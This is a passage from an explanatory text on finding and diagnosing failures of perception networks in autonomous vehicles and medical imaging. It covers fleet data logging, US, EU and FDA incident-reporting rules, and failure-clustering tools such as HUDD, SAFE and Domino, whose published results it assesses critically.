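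Rahman and colleagues describe a related method from medical imaging, reverse classification accuracy. It trains another classifier using a network's outline of an organ on a new scan as the ground truth, then derives a quality score from how that classifier performs. This method also replaces the missing labels with an assumption, in this case that a classifier trained on a bad outline will perform badly.

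Garg and colleagues also show that no formula can avoid making some assumption of this kind. Imagine two cities where glare reduces some roadside figures to the same dark smudge, so they can't be identified from the pixels. Most of the smudges are people in one city and posts in the other. The cameras record the same images in both, and the network outputs "background" every time, so it makes many dangerous mistakes in the first city and few in the second. Any estimate of its mistakes calculated from unlabelled images and outputs must be the same for both cities, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

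These methods assume something about how field data differ from the test set. One common assumption is that the kinds of image may change but the right answer for a given image does not. Another is that only the frequency of each class changes, as when there are more cyclists in summer. Either may be reasonable for a particular fleet, but no amount of unlabelled data can confirm it, because both are assumptions about the right answers, which such data lack.

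The direct check is to label a random sample of frames from service. With 500 frames and an error rate of 8 per cent, the measured rate is accurate to within about 2.4 percentage points, which is enough to expose an estimate that is badly off. But if a failure occurs once in 10,000 frames, a sample of 500 will contain no examples of it 95 times out of 100. To find such rare failures, annotators have to concentrate on frames where a monitor raised an alarm, and also label some where none did.

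## What is recorded and reported, and what do the reports leave out?

An investigator needs the sensor data from the moment of the failure, but a car cannot keep all the data it produces. Suppose each of the thousand cars in the earlier example has a single camera that takes ten images a second, with 2 million pixels per image and 3 bytes per pixel. Each car then produces 60 megabytes a second, and the fleet produces about 1.7 petabytes in an eight-hour day. More cameras, radar and lidar would add to that total. Even with compression, operators have to discard most of the data. They decide in advance which moments to keep, and public authorities decide which of those moments they want reported.

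### What the operator keeps

Cars commonly keep the last half minute or so of sensor data in a rolling buffer, which overwrites the oldest data first. The car saves the buffer and sends it to the operator when a set condition, called an upload trigger, is met. Typical triggers are hard braking, a driver taking over, an alarm from a runtime monitor, or an object that first appears on the car's list of detected objects at close range.

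In the low-sun case, the network first detects the woman 1.6 seconds after she steps onto the road, and the car travels 22 metres in that time. It then brakes at 6 m/s². A trigger set at 4 m/s² would catch this, and the buffer would still hold the images in which the network missed her. But if she had stepped back while the car was 25 metres away, the car would not have braked, and new images would have overwritten those images half a minute later.

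A trigger can also respond to circumstances instead of symptoms of failure. For example, engineers who suspect that low sun causes misses can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and place, and have the cars save a clip whenever it is less than ten degrees above the horizon and roughly straight ahead. These clips will include misses that produced no symptoms, but annotators still have to find them, and the method only covers circumstances that someone already suspects.

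Shadow mode runs a second model, often a candidate for the next release, on the same sensor data as the live network, without influencing the car. Software compares their outputs and saves the scenes where they disagree. As with an ensemble, this reveals fewer failures when the models share weaknesses. Suppose the live network misses 5 per cent of backlit pedestrians and the shadow model misses 4 per cent. If the misses are independent, both miss the same person 0.2 per cent of the time, so disagreement exposes 96 per cent of the live network's misses. If both learned from the same 200 backlit images, they might miss the same person 3.5 per cent of the time, and disagreement would expose only 30 per cent of the live network's misses.

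When a person is driving, the software can compare its planned action with what the driver does. It might save the scene if the driver brakes for something that isn't on its object list. The software doesn't steer during these comparisons, so the recording can't show what would have happened if it had.

People are another source. Test drivers can press a button to mark a moment, passengers complain, and remote staff see the scenes in which a car asks for help. Remote staff have different roles at different companies. According to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*, which summarises reporting by the website Electrek, Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote employees give recommendations that the system can accept or reject. Tesla's remote operators can drive the car, and five of its robotaxis crashed after an operator had taken over. Tesla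 doesn't disclose how often operators step in, so outsiders can't judge whether five crashes is a high number.

Drivers and passengers report the failures they notice. They feel the car brake for a shadow, but few would notice that it had failed to detect a cyclist who was about to turn away.

In a random audit, the operator draws a random sample of ordinary driving, whether or not anyone noticed a problem, and has annotators label it. This is expensive and finds few rare failures, as the earlier sample of 500 frames showed, but it is the only one of these methods that gives every frame a known chance of selection.

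### What replay needs

Replay means running recorded sensor data through the software again to reproduce a failure. It needs the raw images, or something very close to them. Video compression saves space by smoothing away faint differences between neighbouring pixels, which may include the contrast between a woman's grey coat and the glare behind her. A network could therefore detect the woman in the compressed clip after missing her on the road, or the reverse.

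The engineers also need the exact software and weights the car was running, along with settings such as the detection threshold and camera calibration. A fleet that receives regular updates may be several versions ahead by the time anyone opens the file. If the new version detects the woman, the update may have fixed the weakness, or it may only have raised her score from 0.49 to 0.51.

Intermediate outputs help engineers narrow down where the failure began. With only the final object list, an engineer can't tell whether the network gave the woman a score of 0.2 or gave her 0.6 and a later step dropped her. With a log of the scores below the threshold, the engineer could tell which happened without a replay, and could also check whether a replay had reproduced what happened in the car.

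Finally, the sensors' clocks have to be synchronised. Two cars driving towards each other at 50 km/h each close the gap at 28 metres a second. If the lidar's clock runs 50 milliseconds behind the camera's, the oncoming car's position will differ by 1.4 metres between the two recordings. An engineer may then diagnose a sensor disagreement that never existed, or replay the data with the wrong timing and produce a new failure.

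### Why the archive is a biased sample

An archive built from triggers mostly contains the kinds of failure that engineers expected. Suppose a fleet has 100 field failures in rain and 100 in low sun. The engineers have worked on rain for years, and their triggers save 60 of the rain failures but only 10 of the low-sun failures. Rain then accounts for 86 per cent of the archive. A team that ranks problems by number of clips will collect more rain images, retrain the network on them and write more rain triggers, which will skew the next archive even further towards rain.

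Statisticians have a standard correction. If π_i is the probability that the fleet would save failure i, then each saved failure stands for 1/π_i failures, and the estimated total is

N = Σ_i 1/π_i

Here the 60 rain clips count for 60/0.6 = 100 failures, and the 10 low-sun clips for 10/0.1 = 100. The second estimate is much less precise, with a standard deviation of 30 against about 8 for rain, because it depends on so few clips. In practice, the probabilities have to come from a random audit. If no trigger responds to some kind of failure, its π is zero, so it never enters the archive and weighting cannot correct for its absence.

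### What American companies must report

Companies keep most of these archives internal. The largest public record comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. The current order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to the manufacturers, equipment makers and operators that NHTSA names and serves with it, not to private drivers.

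The order distinguishes two groups of systems. Level 2 driver assistance can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must keep watching the road. Automated driving systems, Levels 3 to 5, do the whole driving task, at least in some conditions. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to its end, and if the outcome meets one of these thresholds:

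| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving (Levels 3–5) | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital for treatment, air bag deployment, or a vulnerable road user struck | within five days | within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | within five days | no report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | monthly | no report |
| Less damage, but the vehicle hit another vehicle or an object, or was the only one involved | monthly | no report |

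Vulnerable road users include pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The five calendar days start when the company receives notice of the crash, and an unverified allegation counts as notice. Monthly reports are due on the 15th of the following month. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The definition of a crash requires a physical impact, but the automated vehicle does not have to be part of that impact. For example, when a robotaxi brakes for a shadow and a van swerves into a parked car, the robotaxi counts as involved if someone alleges that its braking contributed to the crash.

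The 30-second window is long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel more than 400 metres. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice that answers comments on the order, NHTSA defends the window on the grounds that it allows for the time a handover takes and for confusion over who is driving. A company therefore can't avoid reporting a crash just because its system returned control a second before the impact. However, the data also include crashes in which a person had already been driving for 25 seconds and the perception network may have played no part.

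### Is the order still in force?

A permanent rule was supposed to replace the order. An undated law-firm note, Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*, gave November as the expected date for a proposal and April 2026 as the order's expiry date. The expiry date probably applies to the previous version, which NHTSA issued on 5 April 2023. The third amendment is dated 24 April 2025 and runs for three years, until April 2028.

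NHTSA did need to renew a separate approval from the Office of Management and Budget, which US agencies must have to collect information of this kind. The office had last granted it for three years on 6 March 2023, and NHTSA applied for a three-year reinstatement in the notice of May 2026. The approval matters because nobody has to respond to a federal information collection that lacks a valid control number from the office. After considering the comments, NHTSA kept the order unchanged and repeated that it was planning a permanent rule.

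Companies continued to report crashes. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an AI-assisted article from late 2026, draws on federal data that include crashes from that September. NHTSA does not seem to have issued the permanent rule. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), dated 19 November, lists a proposal on lighting for automated vehicles and a planned committee on tyre safety, but nothing on crash reporting. A law firm's overview could have missed a proposal, though that would be unlikely for one that affects about a hundred companies.

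### What a crash report contains

The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a typical crash narrative. At 2:53 one morning in June 2026, a Waymo car was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale when an SUV came up fast from behind, crossed two lanes and hit its rear right side. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. In the narrative, Waymo gives the lanes, directions of travel and point of contact, and says the automated system was engaged. It provides no sensor data and does not say whether or when the network detected the SUV.

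It hardly matters in this crash, because a car standing at a red light could have done little. The same is true of many other crashes. The Los Angeles Times, in *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), counted 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The Waymo was stationary in 82 of them, and more than 80 per cent caused no apparent injuries. A crash count is therefore a poor measure of how often perception fails, and it also misses some failures.

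NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for the three fields on its crash report form that are most useful to an investigator: the name of the automation version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. Outsiders can't tell whether two crashes involved the same software if the version is withheld, and they have little information for identifying a triggering condition if the other two fields are. According to AutoGuide, Tesla redacted the narratives of all four Cybercab crashes in the Level 2 data, including one at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia.

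NHTSA sees the unredacted reports and can use them to decide where to look, then formally demand more information, such as sensor logs and software versions. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and credits the Level 2 reports with informing many investigations. If a company changes its software because of a defect, it describes the change in a separate recall report, as Waymo has done several times. Researchers who have only the public file can also use it to decide where to look, but they don't have the underlying evidence.

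### Failures that never become reports

The order's biggest gap for perception is that it requires a report only after an impact. The woman in the grey coat stepped back, so her case would produce no report, although the same network in the same light might kill the next pedestrian. Some commenters on the order in 2026 wanted broader reporting, and NHTSA replied that reports of near misses, or of successful interventions by the system, would add to the burden on companies.

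Crash reports can miss failures at emergency scenes. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) recounts that NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026 about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. Some of these may be perception failures and others planning failures. The order does not require a report when a car stops in front of an ambulance without touching anything, though it does require one when another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi and causes $1,500 of damage. NHTSA found the pattern anyway, but the crash thresholds would not have revealed it.

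Companies also know of weaknesses that have not yet caused a crash. When Tesla extended its robotaxi hours in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m., Elon Musk said they could not run later because the company was trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark", according to the Los Angeles Times. Limiting the hours is a form of containment, and the public learned the reason for it from a social media post.

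Some crashes that meet the thresholds go unreported because the company never hears of them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, explains that most Level 2 cars are privately owned and that some can record or transmit very little. If the owner doesn't complain, or doesn't mention that the system was on, there may be no report. Companies must pass on new information that reaches them, but they don't have to look for it. Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes. One receives data from its cars automatically and learns of 90, while the other depends on owners' complaints and learns of 30. In the public file, the first manufacturer looks three times as dangerous as the second.

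### Counts without a denominator

Crash counts are of little use for judging risk without mileage, and the order does not require companies to report mileage or fleet size. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, while the company was adding robotaxis. The reporting threshold also changed during that period. Since June 2025, companies have not had to file a report when another vehicle lightly hits a stationary robotaxi, so the later figures would probably be higher under the old rules.

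Some companies publish their mileage, but it doesn't always cover the same trips as the crash data. According to AutoGuide, Tesla reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, excluding trips with a safety monitor on board. The 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in the federal file include at least one with a monitor on board, in which a Cybercab drove into a water-filled pothole. Dividing the crashes by the miles would therefore give a meaningless rate.

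Zero injuries in 3.11 million miles is also weaker evidence of a low injury rate than it looks. If injuries occur independently at a rate of r per million miles, the chance of none in m million miles is e^(−rm). With m = 3.11, this chance is 5 per cent when r = 0.96, so the record is compatible with a true rate of almost one injury per million miles.

NHTSA does not claim that the data can support comparisons between companies, and says it can obtain mileage in a follow-up investigation. That is reasonable for an agency looking for defects in one model. But everybody else has only incident counts, without the mileage needed to calculate rates, and newspapers will continue to compare companies on those counts.

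### Should the duties be lighter or heavier?

Companies object to the cost of reporting and question the value of additional reports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the manufacturers of most vehicles sold in the United States, asked for a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days and questioned NHTSA's estimate of the workload, according to the agency's notice. Companies had objected more strongly to the previous version of the requirement, which gave them one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA accepts much of this complaint in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. It acknowledges that companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while its own follow-up often began only several days later, and that reports of the same crash from several companies had caused confusion.

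The remaining reporting burden looks modest. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports and updates a year at two hours each, or about 19,200 hours, down from 31,319 under the old rules. That averages about 175 hours and $22,000 a year for each of 110 companies. The burden varies widely between companies, and industry disputes the two-hour estimate, but even five times the cost would be small for a company that runs a robotaxi fleet.

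Critics object most to what the 2025 amendment removed. Consumer Reports points out in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that a Level 2 crash in which a car has to be towed away no longer needs a report unless it meets one of the other criteria. It argues that the department's priority should be strengthening the programme, not "scaling back requirements". In the consultation, Consumer Reports (2026) also raised concerns about the order's definitions and how much of the data NHTSA publishes. AAMVA, the association of state motor-vehicle administrators, supported the extension in a draft comment and called the order the primary structured way for NHTSA to receive such data.

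The two sides are partly talking about different crashes. NHTSA is probably right that it learns little when another driver scrapes a stationary robotaxi. Leaving out tow-away crashes is a greater loss. A Level 2 car that fails to detect a stopped lorry and hits it at moderate speed may need a tow truck without deploying an air bag or sending anyone to hospital, and that crash could reveal a weakness that thousands of other cars share. For root-cause analysis, a reporting threshold based on what happened, such as a collision with an object the system had not detected, would be better than one based on damage. But the company would then have to check its logs before filing, which the five-day deadline and the reliance on unverified allegations are meant to avoid.

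### European and UN rules

European reporting duties are broader in principle than those in the US. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the authority that approved the vehicle. Its examples of critical incidents include potential safety-relevant gaps as well as collisions, so a manufacturer could have to report a weakness before it causes a crash. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, also asks for prompt reports of serious occurrences and periodic reports on a wider range of occurrences, such as operation outside the operational design domain. These reports go to authorities rather than into a public file like NHTSA's, so outsiders can't easily check how many perception failures they contain.

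Regulation No. 157 also requires a data recorder that logs when the system was switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. Each entry includes the time and a reference to the software version. These entries can show whether the driver or the system was driving. But the required entries don't include camera images or object lists, so they can't show why the system acted as it did.

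Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and serious damage to property. Providers must generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, or within 10 days if someone has died. They must also investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This last requirement is valuable for perception networks because a hasty software update can leave investigators with a system that no longer reproduces the failure.

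Most of the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, including the incident-reporting rules in Article 73, does not apply directly to vehicles covered by type-approval law. Legislators are supposed to consider the Act's requirements for high-risk systems when writing future vehicle rules, but those requirements do not include incident reporting. For AI in medical devices, which have their own incident-reporting rules under EU law, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

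The amending law also postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Until those dates, Article 73 applies to few systems.

### Reports on medical imaging

American rules for medical devices cover some failures that harmed nobody. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), normally within 30 days, and also malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. A similar rule for cars would cover the failure involving the woman in the grey coat.

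Some missed findings may go unreported because the FDA defines a "malfunction" as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If a manufacturer states that its network finds 90 per cent of brain bleeds, it can argue that a missed bleed is one of the expected 10 per cent and that the device met its specification. Only a higher miss rate, perhaps on one brand of scanner, would clearly be a malfunction. Individual doctors have no duty to report.

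*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 reports from the FDA's public database on 25 devices that use machine learning, not all of them for imaging. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82 per cent of the events. Poor input may be the main cause of trouble, or it may equally be that staff notice and report a scan that won't load or an unusable image but miss a plausible wrong answer. The reports can't show which explanation is right, because they don't include unreported cases. Problems with how people used the devices made up only 7 per cent of the events but were about four times as likely to involve harm.

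Hospitals can look for a network's misses among all their patients, including those for whom nobody filed a failure report. A radiologist usually also writes a report on each scan the network analyzes, and a later scan or operation may confirm or correct it. The hospital can compare the network's stored outputs with these findings. Car fleets mostly lack such findings to check against. The radiologist's reading is an imperfect ground truth, particularly if the radiologist saw the network's answer first.

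## How are many failures sorted into a few candidate causes?

Suppose a team has used its fleet's triggers and audits to collect 2,000 images in which the network missed a pedestrian. Any single image has too many possible explanations for the miss. In one, a woman in a grey coat is backlit, but she is also close to a parked van, on a wet road and near the left edge of the picture, and nothing in the image shows which of these mattered. If 60 of the other images also show a backlit pedestrian and have little else in common, backlighting is a hypothesis worth testing.

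Analysts therefore group failing images before they interpret them. A team that has worked on rain for years will probably notice rain when it looks through the images one by one. Software that sorts the images by similarity, without a list of suspected causes, may also group together the 60 images that show glare. Groups of failing inputs that share features are called failure clusters.

### HUDD: grouping by what drove the output

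*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduced HUDD, a tool developed with IEE, a supplier of in-car sensors. One of the paper's examples is a network that uses a picture of a driver's eye to sort the direction of gaze into eight classes, such as "top left".

HUDD starts with the images that the network got wrong in a labelled test set. For each image, it works backwards from the output and calculates how much every neuron contributed. (A neuron is one of the values that a layer calculates.) The method is called layer-wise relevance propagation. In a simple layer, the relevance of neuron i is

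R_i = Σ_k (a_i w⁺_ik / Σ_j a_j w⁺_jk) · R_k

Here a_i is the neuron's value, w⁺_ik is the weight from it to neuron k in the next layer, with negative weights set to zero, and R_k is the relevance neuron k has already received. If neuron k has a relevance of 0.8 and two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to it, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. Repeating this down to the pixels gives a heatmap for every layer. In AlexNet, the older classifier used in most of the experiments, the heatmap for one layer contains 169 × 256 = 43,264 values.

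HUDD then rescales the values in each layer to lie between 0 and 1 and measures how far apart two images a and b are:

d(a, b) = √[Σ_i (H_a,i − H_b,i)²]

The distance between two failures is small when the same neurons drove both outputs, even if the wrong answers differ. This is useful because one weakness can cause several kinds of mistake.

HUDD then groups the images by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. To choose the number of clusters, HUDD plots the average distance within clusters, weighted by cluster size, against the number of clusters, and picks the point where further splitting makes little difference. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. This is a sensible way to group similar images, but it does not check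 whether their similarity is related to the failure.

An engineer now looks at a few images from each cluster. Some of the gaze clusters contained eyes whose pupil was barely visible, and others had gaze directions close to the boundary between two classes. In another cluster, the eyes were looking straight ahead, which the network could not classify correctly because none of its eight classes was "middle centre". This cluster led directly to a root cause, the missing class, which the developers could correct.

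Finally, HUDD selects new images for retraining. It takes a large unlabelled collection and finds, for each new image, the cluster with the most similar failing image. Each cluster c may claim up to

n_c = 0.3 · T · (1 − A) · (size of c / number of failing images)

new images, where T is the size of the test set and A the network's accuracy on it. The gaze network had 132,630 test images and an accuracy of 95.95 per cent, so HUDD picked about 1,600 of 72,500 new images. Annotators label only these. HUDD duplicates images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, and retrains the network on them together with the original training images.

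### SAFE and SEDE

HUDD needs access to the network's internal values, which a carmaker that buys a finished network may not have. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) proposes SAFE, which needs only the failing images. SAFE passes them through VGG-16, a network already trained on a large general collection of photographs, and keeps 512 values that describe each image. It then compresses these to 256 and looks for regions where many images lie close together.

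The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, takes a radius ε and a minimum number of neighbours. An image with at least that many neighbours within ε is a core point. Core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster, along with any other images within ε of them, and DBSCAN labels the remaining images as noise. Clusters can therefore have any shape, and their number doesn't have to be set beforehand. For 1,580 failures of a network that classifies head positions, SAFE used a radius of 0.9 and a minimum of nine neighbours, and found 20 clusters. SAFE's slowest step took at most three and a half minutes in the case studies, compared with up to 65 minutes for HUDD's heatmaps.

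HUDD groups images by the calculation that produced the wrong output, whereas SAFE uses only the features that an unrelated network extracts from the images. If two perception networks failed on the same images for entirely different reasons, SAFE would produce the same clusters for both.

SEDE, a third tool from the same research group, replaces some of the engineer's guesswork with a simulator. *Simulator-based Explanation and Debugging of Hazard-triggering Events in DNN-based Safety-critical Systems* (Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) describes how a search algorithm adjusts the simulator's settings until it produces images similar to a cluster of real failures. A rule-learning program then looks for the settings that distinguish failing images from correct ones. A rule might be "head turned more than 40 degrees and lamp below the chin". This is more useful than a folder of similar pictures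 because an engineer can generate new images that fit the rule and see whether the network fails on them. But a rule can include only conditions that the simulator has settings for, so a simulator without wet roads can't produce a rule about them.

### How did the researchers decide that a cluster had a cause?

HUDD and SAFE were tested on the same six networks. Four analyse simulated images of faces or eyes to determine gaze direction, drowsiness, head position and the location of facial features. The other two use real photographs to recognise traffic signs and to tell whether a person wears glasses. HUDD sorted between 506 and 5,371 failures per network into 14 to 20 clusters, except for the facial-feature network, which had 71 clusters. If engineers look at five images per cluster, they inspect between 1.5 and 23 per cent of the failures. SAFE sorted the glasses network's failures, about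 820 in total, into only two clusters, which leaves nearly all the interpretation to the engineer.

The researchers used the simulator's record of the settings behind each image to judge the clusters objectively. They first listed "unsafe" values at which they expected failures, such as a gaze angle on the boundary between two classes. They counted a cluster as explained if one of the listed settings varied at least 50 per cent less within the cluster than among all failures and its average in the cluster was close to an unsafe value.

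By this standard, HUDD explained 13 of 15 gaze clusters, 8 of 14 drowsiness clusters and 15 of 17 head-position clusters. SAFE explained a median of 86, 100 and 90 per cent of its clusters, respectively, over ten training runs. The researchers left out the facial-feature network because they could not say in advance which settings would cause failures.

The standard is more lenient than it looks. "Close" means within a quarter of the distance between neighbouring unsafe values. The gaze boundaries are 45 degrees apart, so any angle within 11.25 degrees of a boundary qualifies. That is half of all possible angles, so a cluster with a random average gaze angle would pass this part of the test half the time. Head position has two angles, and a cluster that was tight on both would have a 75 per cent chance of passing on at least one if the averages were random. HUDD's 88 per cent is only modestly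 better than that.

Another problem with the drowsiness figures is that the list of unsafe values Attaoui and colleagues used for that network includes the boundaries between the gaze network's eight classes. The drowsiness network only decides whether an eye is open or closed, so these boundaries have no role in its labels. In one run that the paper reports in detail, four of the ten unsafe values that SAFE's drowsiness clusters matched were gaze boundaries.

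Two head-position clusters that failed the test may be the most interesting result. Fahmy and colleagues looked at the images and saw bright white teeth, which were not visible in any training image and were not on the list of expected causes. Discovering something unexpected is the best reason to use such a tool, but a score based on that list doesn't count such discoveries.

### Does retraining on the clusters prove the point?

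If the clusters capture real causes, retraining on new images that resemble them should improve the network more than retraining on random ones. The researchers tested this by labelling a similar number of new images for each method. The baseline in the table is the better of two simple approaches, retraining on random new images or retraining only on the random images that the network got wrong.

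| Accuracy on the test set (per cent) | Before | Best baseline | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 96.0 | 95.8 | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| Drowsiness | 88.0 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 96.3 |
| Head position | 44.1 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 69.6 |
| Facial features | 45.0 | 73.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 |
| Traffic signs | 81.7 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| Glasses | 84.1 | 96.7 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

HUDD improved on the original networks by up to 30 percentage points and SAFE by up to 34, but most of the improvement came simply from having more images. HUDD beat the best baseline by 0.3 to 2.1 points. SAFE did better than HUDD, but its largest lead, on facial features, came when it used 659 newly labelled images and HUDD used 502.

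Even these margins may overstate the tools' advantage. Both tools cluster the failures in the test set, choose new images that resemble those failures, and are then tested on the same test set. The baselines did not have this help. A fair comparison would need a second test set that was not used to choose the images.

Clustering also tends to miss a cause that all the failures share, because it separates them by their differences. The head-position network, for example, was right on 94 per cent of its training images but only 44 per cent of its test images. The simulator had used six face models for training and a different one for testing, and Fahmy and colleagues attribute the drop largely to this. No cluster could have revealed the lack of variety in the training faces, because every failing image showed the same unfamiliar face. The new images for retraining came from two further face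 models, which probably explains why even the simple baseline raised accuracy by almost 23 points.

### A test with planted causes

A better way to evaluate clusters is to create failures whose cause is known. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, used this approach to evaluate 99 combinations of methods, including variants of HUDD and SAFE. They took images that a network had classified correctly and altered them until it failed. For example, they darkened or blurred the image, added noise, drew a mask over a driver's mouth, or put a washing machine on the back seat. Because the network had been right before the change, the change must have caused the failure.

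They mixed these images with ordinary failures and measured purity and coverage. Purity is the share of a cluster's images that belong to its most common planted cause. Coverage is the share of planted causes that account for 90 per cent or more of the images in at least one cluster.

The method they recommend extracts features with VGG-16, as SAFE does, then compresses them with UMAP, which is designed to keep similar images close together, and clusters them with DBSCAN. It reached an average purity of 94.3 per cent and a coverage of 96.7 per cent. Heatmaps generally did worse. The researchers suggest this is because blur or darkness affects the whole image, while a heatmap shows which parts drove the output. Two blurred faces may end up in different clusters because one has a shadow on the mouth and the other on the eyes.

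These are good results, but the planted causes were easy to see. A washing machine on the back seat changes an image much more than a grey coat does. Rare causes were harder to find. When a cause accounted for less than 18 per cent of the failures, the coverage of the recommended method fell from 100 to 85 per cent, and no method did well when the share was below 5 per cent. The researchers claim in their abstract that the results hold for causes found in only a small percentage of failing images, but this is true only down to about 5 per cent. The 60 images with glare in the opening example are 3 per cent of the 2,000, so DBSCAN might discard them as noise or scatter them among other clusters.

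An engineer also has to merge clusters afterwards, because the recommended method produced 174 clusters for 28 planted causes, about six for each. Methods based on K-means, an older algorithm, produced 18 to 24 clusters but found far fewer of the causes.

The researchers repeated the test with failures that they had not planted, using the simulator's settings as the reference. The recommended method again achieved 100 per cent coverage, with 87 per cent purity. But the test could include only failures that matched one of the researchers' listed settings. It left out 223 of the drowsiness network's 506 failures and 715 of the head-position network's 1,580, so nearly half of these networks' failures had no known explanation against which to check the clusters. The researchers suspect that some of these failures come from combinations of settings, such as a lamp and a head position that together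 cast a shadow on the nose.

Missed pedestrians would also be harder to sort for other reasons. Most of the networks in these studies processed images in which a face or another object filled much of the picture. In a street scene, the pedestrian may occupy 1 per cent of the pixels, and a general-purpose network such as VGG-16 might group the images by type of street. One of the networks in the comparison did locate cars on real roads, but the researchers counted it as failing only when it reported a car in the wrong place, not when it missed one. With HUDD, an engineer would also have to choose which output to start from, since a missed pedestrian has no entry on the list of detected objects. A natural choice would be the low pedestrian score at the place where the pedestrian was missed.

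### Slice discovery: including the correct outputs

HUDD and SAFE cluster only the failures, so they can't show whether a feature is more common among failures than elsewhere. Suppose 30 per cent of the missed pedestrians were on wet roads. Wet roads are a possible cause if only 10 per cent of all pedestrians were on them, but not if 30 per cent were. Either method might produce a "wet road" cluster in both cases.

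Slice discovery methods avoid this by grouping correct and incorrect outputs together. A slice is a group of inputs with something in common, and the aim is to find slices with an unusually high error rate. A well-known method, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), starts with a model trained on pairs of images and captions. The model turns images and text into vectors, and places a photograph of a dog close to the words "a photo of a dog".

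Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of K overlapping groups:

p(z, y, ŷ) = Σ_k π_k · N(z; μ_k, Σ_k) · P_k(y)^γ · P_k(ŷ)^γ

Here z is the image's vector, y the ground truth and ŷ the network's output. Group k contains a share π_k of the images. Its vectors follow a normal distribution N around the mean μ_k, and P_k gives the frequency of each true class and each output in the group. γ controls how much the errors affect the grouping. If γ is 0, the groups depend only on appearance. As γ rises, the model increasingly separates pedestrians that the network found from those it missed, even if they look fairly similar.

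To describe a slice in words, Domino subtracts the class's average vector from the slice's average vector. The difference represents what distinguishes the slice, and Domino looks for the phrases whose vectors match it best. For missed pedestrians, the top phrase might be "a person in front of the sun".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases where they knew which group the model was weak on. Domino identified the group in 36 per cent of cases, 12 points more than earlier methods, and produced the group's exact name in 35 per cent. Both figures are far below the 97 per cent coverage in the test with planted causes. The two measures are different, but much of the gap is probably because a subtle category of object is harder to pick out than a darkened image.

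More recent methods use language models to suggest explanations. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2025) retrieves sentences from captions or radiology reports that match the images a classifier gets right better than the ones it gets wrong. A large language model turns these sentences into hypotheses, and software tests each one by comparing the classifier's results on images with and without the suspected attribute. One application is finding collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Classifiers for this task are known to rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they tend to miss untreated patients, who most need to be found.

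Testing the hypotheses is better than only naming a cluster, but the test also relies on an image–text model to identify which images have the attribute. If that model can't recognise a faint chest drain, it will sort the images wrongly and the comparison will be unreliable. Researchers have validated these methods mostly on collections with known biases, where they can check the answer. A language model's training data may already describe the chest drain problem, so finding it again is weaker evidence that a method works than finding a weakness nobody has described.

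### What a cluster can and cannot show

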